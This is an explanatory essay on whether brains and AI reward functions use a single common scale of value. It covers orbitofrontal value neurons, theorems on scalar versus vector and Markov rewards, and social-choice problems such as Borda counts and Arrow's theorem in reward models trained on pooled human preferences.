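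The same areas also represent much besides value. *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Moneta, Grossman and Schuck, 2024) describes neurons that mix value with information about the current task and the expected outcome. Knudsen and Wallis suggest that the hippocampus maps how situations lead to one another and the orbitofrontal cortex calculates what each situation is worth. They think it is too early to abandon the value hypothesis completely.

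### Values that shift with the alternatives

Hayden and Niv argue that none of these recordings establishes a common currency. An option's value on a common scale should not depend on what else is available. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv interpret this as the result of a comparison, whereas the hypothesis requires values that exist before the comparison. In later studies that presented two offers in turn, responses to the second offer tracked the difference in value between the two offers.

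Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that neurons' responses to one juice did not depend on which other juice was available. The two results may be compatible, because Padoa-Schioppa later found that neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second for no juice and 20 times for three drops, the largest amount in the session. In a session with amounts of up to nine drops, the same neuron might fire 20 times a second for nine drops and only 10 times for three. Replacing the other juice would then change the neuron's response only if it changed the range.

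This rescaling doesn't rule out a single utility function. The zero and unit of a cardinal utility function are arbitrary, and within each session the firing rate still preserves the order of the amounts and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. But 10 firings a second stood for one drop in the first session and now stand for three, so nobody can tell an option's value from the firing rate alone. And if the neurons for grape and apple juice rescale by different amounts, the brain has to correct for this when it compares the juices, or the monkey's preferences will change with the range.

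The small number of rewards in most experiments causes another problem. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis trained a program to recognise from monkeys' neural activity which of four amounts of juice a picture signalled. Hayden and Niv object that the neurons might just identify the four rewards without placing them on a scale. They propose showing two pictures together, each signalling 0.05 ml, to see whether the neurons respond as they do to a single picture signalling 0.10 ml. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this. However, a neuron that responded only to the volume of juice would pass their test too. A test of a common currency would have to combine different goods, such as juice and food.

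Rich and Wallis's recordings are evidence that these signals play a role in choice. The neurons alternated between representing one option and the other, and when they alternated more, the monkeys took longer to decide and were more likely to choose the worse option.

### Choosing without stored values

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In their example, four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A program called an actor-critic can learn to choose well among them. The critic estimates how much juice to expect in the situation as a whole, which is 2.25 drops if the program acts at random. The actor stores a tendency to take each action, which it strengthens when the action beats the estimate by giving 3 drops and weakens when the action gives only 1 or 2. The program ends up repeating one of the two best actions,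 with tendencies such as 0, 0, 1 and 0. These numbers do not show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

They also cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When participants then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, although its value was clearly lower. This would make sense if they had learned to pick that option and avoid the other, but also if they had learned values relative to the average in each pair. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed scale than against values in general.

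The actor-critic program also needs a common scale. It doesn't need a stored value for each action, but it learns from a reward that is a single number. If the actions led to juice, warmth and company, something would have to score all three in the same units. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency in this sense, but they add that the rewards need not be consistent or transitive in the way economists require.

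Other methods of choosing avoid even this. A person looking for an apartment could compare rents first, and consider size only if the rents are similar. In laboratory studies people do tend to look up information one attribute at a time, instead of evaluating each option as a whole. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no universal scale and compare options by whichever standard matters at the time. A university might choose between two job candidates by research or by teaching, but no exchange rate says how many citations make up for a lower teaching score. If both standards matter, the most that people can do is count how many standards each option wins on. This can produce cycles, as in their example of three apartments:

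| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

Suppose someone compares apartments two at a time and picks the one that is better on more attributes. Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, 2 beats 3 on location and rent, and 3 beats 1 on rent and size, so these choices form a cycle. Walasek and Brown attribute the inconsistencies in people's choices to such methods. In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, one ranking accounted for most of the choices of most participants, which suggests that people often avoid these cycles. Walasek and Brown can reply that usually only one standard matters in everyday choices.

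They also warn that simple methods of choosing can produce brain signals that look like values. For example, choosing by the attribute that differs most between the options leads to predictions that closely match those of a utility model. A defender of the common currency replied that this method fails when the options are different kinds of goods, because it has to compare amounts of variation across attributes. This objection is fair against that method, but it doesn't apply to counting how many attributes each option wins on, which requires no such comparison.

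The hardest objection to answer is that researchers infer values from choices, so anything that influences choices, such as attention, will correlate with value. Hayden and Niv say that to be convincing, value neurons would have to keep the same activity when a preference changes for a reason other than value. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, found something close to this. In 241 sessions, they offered two monkeys juices either together or one after the other, and the monkeys favored the second juice when the offers came in turn. From behavior alone, researchers cannot tell whether the monkeys valued a juice more when it came second or whether the bias entered later. The neurons that track offer values did not show the bias, which appeared only in activity associated with comparing the offers.

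On this interpretation, the monkeys sometimes chose the juice that had the lower value in their neural signals. But each of these offer value neurons tracks one juice, and a neuron that registered only the amount of that juice would also be unaffected by the order of the offers. The result is therefore clearer evidence that the signals differ from choices than that they share a scale.

### Several drives in one agent

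Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to a food when the animal has eaten its fill of it, as Rolls (2025) recounts. The value of food therefore depends on the animal's needs, and an animal has several needs at once. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning, which combines these needs into one number. Each need i has a current level hᵢ and a target level hᵢ*. The animal's overall drive, D, measures how far it is from all its targets:

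D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and an animal is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. D is √(81 + 1), or about 9.06. A unit of food reduces D to √(16 + 1), or about 4.12, for a reward of 4.93. A unit of water reduces it to 9, for a reward of 0.06. If the animal were 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, the two rewards would be swapped. A single reward can therefore reflect needs that change in urgency if it depends on the animal's internal state as well as on what the animal obtains.

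Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether an agent does better with one reward or several. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources in different places. Each agent had four internal levels that started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and fell slightly at every step. One type of agent used a single neural network and the formula above. The other had four networks, or modules, each rewarded only for bringing its own level closer to the target. Each module scored the possible moves, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total score. The two types had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

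Dulberg and colleagues measured the levels' average distance from their targets during the second half of 30,000 steps. The single-reward agent did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start. The modular agent needed almost no random moves to match or beat the best single-reward agents. The researchers suggest that its modules explore for one another, because a module seeking water takes the others to places they would not have visited.

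In another test, they fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single-reward agent let them drift and did not clearly recover. Part of this difference may come from the formula used to calculate the single reward. If one other level is 2 units short and the rest are on target, closing the gap normally earns a reward of 4. With the fourth level stuck 15 units from its target, the same improvement earns the single-reward agent only about 0.04, while the module responsible for that improvement still receives 4. A single reward that added the four drives separately would also have stayed at 4. The test is therefore evidence against this formula, but not necessarily against combining needs into a single reward.

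*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, reports similar advantages in a wider range of simulated environments. Modular agents coped better with changes and still did well as the number of needs grew. The paper suggests this may explain why people have long been described as having "multiple selves". *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the work as an extension of homeostatic theory in which separate agents compete over each action.

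These simulations show that separate drives can be useful, but not that brains are built this way. The modular agent in the 2022 experiment still relies on a common scale, since adding the modules' scores makes sense only if they use comparable units. All four needs had the same targets and starting levels, which made their scores easy to combine, but hunger and loyalty to a friend might be harder to add.

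### How people choose and what they value

Participants in the debate over whether reward is enough to produce intelligence cite this research, but it is mainly evidence about how brains produce choices. Suppose researchers found neurons that scored an honest letter of condolence and a kind one on the same scale. This could explain how the brain of a writer who can send only one letter chooses between them, but it would not show that one letter is better, or that the writer believes it is. Raz could accept that the brain chooses between law and music by comparing firing rates and still hold that neither career is better than the other.

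A person whose brain has no common scale for values might still have a utility function, since someone who compares apartments one attribute at a time might still rank them consistently. Researchers have to study the choices people make to find out whether they rank options consistently.

Neural signals also cannot show which preferences a person would endorse. Hayden and Niv define value as how much someone wants a thing, as shown by choice, not how much the person likes it. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette more than anything else on offer, and a brain scan might show this accurately. Whether an AI system should offer the cigarette depends on how much weight to give the smoker's decision to quit, which the strength of the craving does not settle.

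## Whether one number can express any goal

In reinforcement learning, designers usually express an agent's goal as a scalar reward, a single number the agent receives at each step. Researchers disagree about whether every goal can be expressed this way. Since 2021, several have proved theorems on the question, and their answers depend on what they count as a goal.

### Two hypotheses about reward

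In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can "be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis, and Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a later discussion of its legacy. Suppose a designer wants a taxi to be safe, punctual and cheap to run. If the hypothesis is true, some scoring system gives a higher average score to whichever taxi the designer prefers.

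Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which made the bolder proposal that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. The paper gives the example of an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company. The paper suggests that the choice of reward hardly matters, because an agent in a complex world needs the same abilities whatever it is trying to get.

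Either hypothesis could be true without the other. The pebble collector might become intelligent even if no reward could express what people want from it. It is also possible that a reward can express every goal but that no agent will ever learn to talk by maximising one. Silver and colleagues point out the difference in a footnote, but they also write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and different attitudes to risk, and their critics concentrated on this claim.

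### The case for several numbers

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents should receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. Their example is a self-driving car, which has to limit travel time, energy use, and harm to passengers, other people, animals and property.

Their argument begins with the information lost when scores are added together. Suppose one answer scores 1 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness, and another scores 0.2 and 1. With equal weights, both get 0.6. If the developer later decides to weight honesty at 0.8 and kindness at 0.2, the answers should get 0.84 and 0.36, but nobody can work this out from the two scores of 0.6 alone.

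The people who set the weights may not know the right ones in advance. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe a mining company that could send most of its workers to explore a new site, at the risk of breaking its supply contracts. The managers know the penalty in the contracts but can't put a figure on the damage to the company's reputation. An agent could learn the best plan for each of several possible figures and let the managers choose between the plans.

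The right weights can also change after training. An agent that has tracked each objective separately can then recalculate the total reward, while an agent trained only on the total needs new experience. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley mention climate change, animal rights and public health as issues on which people's priorities have shifted quickly.

The critics' last argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. They think further objectives, such as safety and obeying the law, would make such behaviour less likely.

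Vamplew and colleagues also argue that some abilities, such as social intelligence, need several objectives. But they accept that an agent with a single reward could develop several objectives of its own. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals that seek food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues reply that building the objectives in would be more practical. Their concession weakens their case against the claim about intelligence, and leaves mainly an argument about how designers should specify what they want.

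### A compromise that no weighted sum picks

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose a writer can send one of three letters of condolence. The honest letter scores 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness, the kind letter scores 0 for honesty and 1 for kindness, and the compromise scores 0.4 for both. If honesty has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The weights add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and either the honest letter or the kind letter always has a higher total than the compromise.

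On a graph of honesty against kindness, the compromise lies below the straight line between the two extreme letters. Maximizing a weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge of the graph, so no choice of w selects the compromise. If the compromise scored 0.6 for both qualities, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6.

A writer who judges each letter by its worse quality would choose the original compromise, because 0.4 is better than 0. But the writer could also toss a coin between the extreme letters, which gives an average of 0.5 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness. Whether the coin toss beats the compromise depends on when the writer takes the smaller score:

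| | Average honesty | Average kindness | Smaller of the two averages | Average of the smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest letter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind letter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column suits someone who cares about each outcome. A bereaved person, for example, receives only one letter and is not comforted by knowing that a different one would have been kinder. The column before it suits someone who cares about averages. A parent with one sweet and two children, for example, might toss a coin to give both the same chance.

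One number per outcome can describe the preferences of the writer who cares about each letter. The compromise gets 0.4, the other letters get 0, and the writer maximises the average of these numbers. This is an ordinary utility function, although it is not a weighted sum of honesty and kindness. But no such numbers can describe the preferences of the parent, who thinks the coin toss is better than giving the sweet to either child. The value of the toss would have to be the average of two numbers and also higher than both. The parent's preference breaks independence, the axiom that a part shared by two lotteries doesn't affect which is better.

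The three letters are therefore a good argument against adding up scores with fixed weights, but they count against a single number only for people who care about averages as the parent does.

### Goals that no Markov reward captures

The letters involve a single choice, but most agents act over many steps. A state is the agent's situation at a given step, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A Markov reward depends only on what is happening now, such as the current state and action. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind.

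Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one example, an agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that depends only on the agent's position and its next move cannot express this. Singh and Precup, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*.

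They prove the point with a smaller example that has two states and two actions. Imagine a robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and sets the light in each room to red or blue. The designer wants the rooms to have different colours and doesn't mind which is which. The state records only which room the robot is in. Let K(red) be the total reward the robot earns over time from choosing red in the kitchen, H(blue) the total from choosing blue in the hall, and so on. The four policies earn:

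- K(red) + H(blue), which the designer accepts
- K(blue) + H(red), which the designer accepts
- K(red) + H(red), which the designer rejects
- K(blue) + H(blue), which the designer rejects

The two accepted totals add up to K(red) + K(blue) + H(red) + H(blue), and so do the two rejected totals. So no choice of rewards can make both accepted policies earn more than both rejected ones.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues randomly picked sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The problem was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The failures are therefore not limited to a few contrived cases. But real designers don't pick their goals at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often they will run into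 the problem.

The result also depends on treating a goal as a set of acceptable policies. If the goal is to follow one particular policy, a Markov reward always exists, because the designer can give 1 point for each action that matches the policy and take away 1 point for any other. But a designer who could write down the right action for every state would have little need for a learning agent. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. A useful reward must therefore also rank the imperfect policies that an agent might learn.

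### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Other researchers have worked out which goals a scalar reward can express. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history has a utility. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far:

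reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

If the utility goes from 0 to 3 and then to 2, the rewards are 3 and −1, which add up to the final utility of 2. So under the four axioms, one number per step is always enough, as long as it can depend on everything that has happened.

A Markov reward needs more. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add the assumption that preferences about the future depend only on the current state, and not on how the agent reached it. They prove that the utility of a step t followed by a future h must then have this form:

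u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for step t, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the value of everything after that step. In a card game, for example, one move might win 2 points and triple the stakes. If the rest of the game would otherwise be worth 5 points, the move and what follows are worth 2 + 3 × 5 = 17 points. A plain sum of rewards is correct only if m(t) is always 1, which requires a stronger axiom.

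Bowling and colleagues give a single fifth axiom that covers the usual versions of reinforcement learning, including those in which later rewards count for less. When later rewards count in full, the axiom requires that people not care which of two equally likely futures is delayed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone goes to a concert or to the dentist, and one of the two would come after an hour's wait. Someone who hates waiting for the dentist but enjoys looking forward to a concert would prefer the wait to come before the concert, which breaks the axiom.

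They conclude that the reward hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that satisfy all five axioms. They don't regard people's inconsistent choices as a counterexample, because a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. That reply is fair when a designer can state the goal, but it helps less when someone has to work out the goal from those choices.

The axioms do exclude some goals that designers might reasonably have. One is to get as much work done as possible while keeping the average safety score at 0 or above. Suppose a fast job scores 1 for work and −1 for safety, and a careful job scores 0 for work and 1 for safety. Plan A tosses a coin between the two, which gives an average of 0.5 for work and 0 for safety. Plan B does only fast jobs, which gives 1 for work and −1 for safety. B breaks the safety rule, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose each plan has a 50% chance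 of being replaced by a careful job. A then averages 0.25 for work and 0.5 for safety, while B averages 0.5 for work and 0 for safety. Both now meet the rule and B gets more work done, so the designer prefers B. The independence axiom does not allow this reversal, because both plans changed in the same way.

The completeness axiom excludes goals under which some outcomes can't be compared. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn that anyone who specifies a Markov reward is committed to all five axioms, and so must reject incommensurable values. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals, but do not suggest giving up rewards.

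### Missing history and missing dimensions

These results involve two different limits. A Markov reward does not depend on the past, and a scalar reward is a single number. A richer description of the state can remove the first limit but not the second.

If the state also records the colour the robot chose in the previous room, the designer can give a point whenever the new colour is different. The same fix works for an agent that should balance two objectives over a long job. Suppose the agent can gain one unit of either objective at each step, and its final result is only as good as the lower total. If the state includes both totals, the reward can be the increase in the lower one. At totals of 3 and 1, a unit of the second objective raises the lower total from 1 to 2 and earns 1 point, while a unit of the first earns nothing.

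A scalar reward can also express aversion to risk, but often only if the state includes the reward accumulated so far. Someone might prefer a reliable total of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the usual settings, designers cannot produce this caution just by changing a Markov reward, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent already has.

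In the worst case, this repair requires the state to include the agent's whole past, which may be too much to store or learn from. Some rules also delay the reward. For example, an agent that has to finish a job above a safety threshold may cross the threshold and later fall back below it, so a simple design gives no reward until the end, which makes learning slow.

Adding memory to the state does not remove the second limit. The parent with one sweet makes a single choice, so there is no history to add. Memory also doesn't help someone who gives honesty strict priority over kindness and accepts no risk to it, or someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music.

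Skalse and Abate have a theorem about goals that rank policies by their average totals on several objectives. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking matches a weighted sum of the separate rewards:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Except in special cases, such as when only one objective makes a difference, three ways of combining objectives fail this test: judging policies by their worst average, giving one objective strict priority, and counting how many targets a policy meets. A designer can still give each policy a single score, such as 0.5 for the coin toss between letters. But a standard agent learns to maximise an average of rewards for what happens, and that score is not such an average.

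Miura's (2023) *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* uses several rewards in its version of the two-state task and sets a minimum total for each that an acceptable policy must reach. For the robot's lights, the first reward adds 1 point for every red light and the second subtracts 1. Each step's points count for 90% as much as the previous step's. On the first reward, a robot totals 0 if it never chooses red, 10 if it always does, and about 4.7 or 5.3 if it chooses red in only one room. Requiring at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second accepts exactly the policies the designer wants. Miura proves that enough dimensions can separate any set of acceptable policies from any set of unacceptable ones, provided that each policy always takes the same action in the same state and that no acceptable policy produces the same pattern of behaviour as an unacceptable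 one.

The second reward in this example is the first with its sign reversed. It sets an upper limit on red, which a single total with a minimum cannot do, but it adds no information about the lights. The theorem may also require as many dimensions as there are unacceptable policies, and these dimensions need not correspond to anything people value.

Neither memory nor extra dimensions are enough to express goals about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", one of Skalse and Abate's examples. If the designer knows the building, a reward can penalise entering any room with no way back. But those rooms differ from one building to another, and no fixed Markov reward works in every building.

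### Once the trade-offs are fixed

The defenders' best reply is that an agent has to decide how to trade off its objectives before it can act, and once it has, a single number is enough. The critics' own method supports this, because their agents receive a list of rewards but use a utility function to turn the list into one number and choose by that. On this view, the dispute is only about whether the designer combines the objectives before training or the agent combines them afterwards.

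The reply answers the argument from compromises, because a designer who wants the balanced letter can use the smaller of its two scores as the reward. It also answers much of the argument about safety. If a designer forgets to mention harm to people, a vector reward omits it just as a scalar does. A scalar reward also doesn't have to favour endless collecting. Vamplew and colleagues themselves suggest a utility that falls once the agent has enough. For example, if the utility is minus the distance from a target of 100 pebbles, 100 pebbles score 0 and 150 score −50. The pebble collector is dangerous because its goal is unlimited and leaves out most of what people care about, and a vector reward can have both faults.

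Listing objectives separately may still have a practical advantage, since designers might find it easier to notice what is missing. Vamplew and colleagues report that in some of their tests on avoiding side effects, single-objective agents took much more time and effort to tune for safe behavior than multi-objective ones. They acknowledge that multi-objective agents generally need more computing power.

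The reply doesn't address the arguments about unknown and changing trade-offs, because it applies only when the trade-offs are already fixed. A developer could keep the separate scores and recompute the total whenever priorities change, but then the separate scores are worth keeping. Separate scores also help explain decisions. An agent that has them can report that turning left takes a few seconds longer and halves the chance of hitting someone, while an agent with only a total can report only that turning left scored higher.

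The reply also fails for goals with no exchange rate to fix, such as strict priorities and gaps in preference. Anyone who claims that rational goals never take these forms must defend continuity and completeness, and the money-pump arguments for those axioms are among the most disputed. The reply also doesn't cover the parent with one sweet, who knows exactly what to do but violates independence.

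Critics have since applied the same arguments to language models. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that when developers add up scores for different values, a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious breach of safety, and they repeat the point that weighted sums miss some compromises. Both objections apply when developers train separate scores and add them with fixed weights, but they don't automatically apply to a reward model trained on raters' overall judgments. Such a model can learn to score a balanced answer highest if raters prefer it. It can also read the whole conversation, so its score can depend on earlier turns.

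Bao and colleagues tested four language models on 91 prompts involving conflicting values, disagreement between groups, or missing information. They judged that only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly, for example by asking whether a user was authorised to test a computer system. But they did not compare models trained with scalar rewards to models trained with vector rewards, so the failures could equally come from the training examples or from raters who preferred a quick, confident answer.

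## Differences between people and what a shared reward model learns

A reward model trained on many people's judgements has to give each answer one score, even when people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10, and everyone always chooses the answer they value more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model using the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns score gaps into choice probabilities, scores A ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B, even though the average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

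Collecting more comparisons of A and B would not help, because we couldn't use them to distinguish this population from one in which the 40% value B at 1 instead of 10. Both populations would make exactly the same choices, but in the second, B's average value would be 0.4 and A would be the better answer.

### Pooled training as a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but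 seriously harms the students who need the money.

When context is hidden, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, where C is a clumsy paraphrase of B. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so training ranks B first even though most people prefer A.

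| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B also has the higher average value, but this is a coincidence, because the scores would be the same if the 40% barely preferred B to A.

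*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the Borda result. The best-fitting scores predict each answer's actual average win rate exactly. Against the same set of opponents, a higher score always predicts a higher win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual win rates.

Language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in the training data is partly accidental. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must decide which answers count as close. How often each answer appears also matters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two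 others.

Before training, many developers reduce each pair of answers to its majority verdict, another decision that looks purely technical. This changes the voting rule to one that counts how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. A then comes first, because 60% of people prefer it to both B and C. Raters can also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would drop to 40% and A would win.

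The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups rate summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But if people always choose the summary they value more, the medium one wins two thirds of its comparisons and gets the highest score. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", though a developer who wanted everyone to get a summary of some value would also choose the medium one.

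Pooling does less harm when the differences between raters are noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches average utility if people's valuations vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Lapses of attention might meet this condition, but the condition fails when one answer divides people much more than the others do.

The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank answer A above answer B even when every rater prefers B, because doing so lets it fit the other comparisons better.

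### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three letters of condolence:

- Ann prefers the honest letter to the kind one, and the kind one to the brief one.
- Ben prefers the kind letter to the brief one, and the brief one to the honest one.
- Cleo prefers the brief letter to the honest one, and the honest one to the kind one.

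Two of the three people prefer the honest letter to the kind one, two prefer the kind letter to the brief one, and two prefer the brief letter to the honest one. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Each letter is chosen in half of its comparisons, so a reward model trained on all three people's choices gives the letters equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. It would learn the same scores if all three people were indifferent.

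In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that take people's rankings of three or more options and produce a group ranking that is complete and transitive. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and is different from the independence axiom for lotteries.
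- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Scores always produce a complete and transitive ranking. With a separate score for each answer, pooled Bradley-Terry training also respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It must therefore violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as it did when the paraphrase C reversed the ranking of A and B.

The theorem does not show how often such failures happen. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that guarantees in this field are typically worst-case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. If answers differed only in length, for example, and each person liked an answer less the further it was from their ideal length, majority preferences would not form cycles. Cycles can form when answers also differ in honesty, tone and politics.

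Arrow's theorem also uses only rankings, which can't show that the 40% care ten times as much about B as the 60% care about A. Ratings or choices between lotteries could supply each person's cardinal utilities, but the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that such utilities don't remove the problem unless we can also compare them between people.

### The case for one shared function

John Harsanyi, another economist, gave the best argument for a single function in 1955. His theorem makes three assumptions:

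1. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from an arbitrary constant:

W(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + … + wₙ·uₙ(x)

If the group also sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

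The third assumption means that the group's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. For each person and for the group, the expected utility of a coin toss between two lotteries is the average of the two lotteries' expected utilities. The function from individual to group expected utilities must therefore preserve averages, so it is linear, which gives the weighted sum.

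The theorem makes it hard to object to a shared reward function just because people differ. A developer who wants an AI system to make consistent decisions under risk, and to be indifferent between two options whenever all the people are, must accept some weighted sum of those people's utilities as the reward.

But each assumption can be challenged. A parent who would rather toss a coin for a sweet than give it to one child violates independence, and so does a group that cares about giving people a fair chance. People with strict priorities or gaps in their preferences don't satisfy the axioms as individuals. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Two neighbours may both want to bet on a match because each expects their own team to win, so their unanimous preference for betting rests on beliefs that can't both be right.

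Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. Because each person's unit is arbitrary, we can divide the utilities of the 40% by ten without changing any of their choices. With equal weights, B's average then falls from 4 to 0.4, and A has the higher average. Equal weighting is therefore undefined until somebody decides how large one person's unit is compared with another's.

### Comparing strength of preference between people

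One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is to give each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. This treats a wealthy student who has to skip a paragraph about the Pell Grant as having as much at stake as a student who cannot afford college without the grant. With only two options, adding up these scores is also the same as taking a majority vote. Another way is to measure how much people would pay, but rich people can pay more for things they care less about.

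Researchers can also ask people to rate answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants move a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" and recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100. They warn that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are, since one person's 90 may be another's 70.

Another approach infers strength of preference from how consistently a person chooses. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same amount of noise, a person who picks B over A 99% of the time has a stronger preference than one who picks it 60% of the time. But people can also be consistent because a difference is easy to see, like the rater who always picks the neater layout. Studies that Halpern and colleagues cite suggest that the time a rater takes to choose may also give some information about strength of preference.

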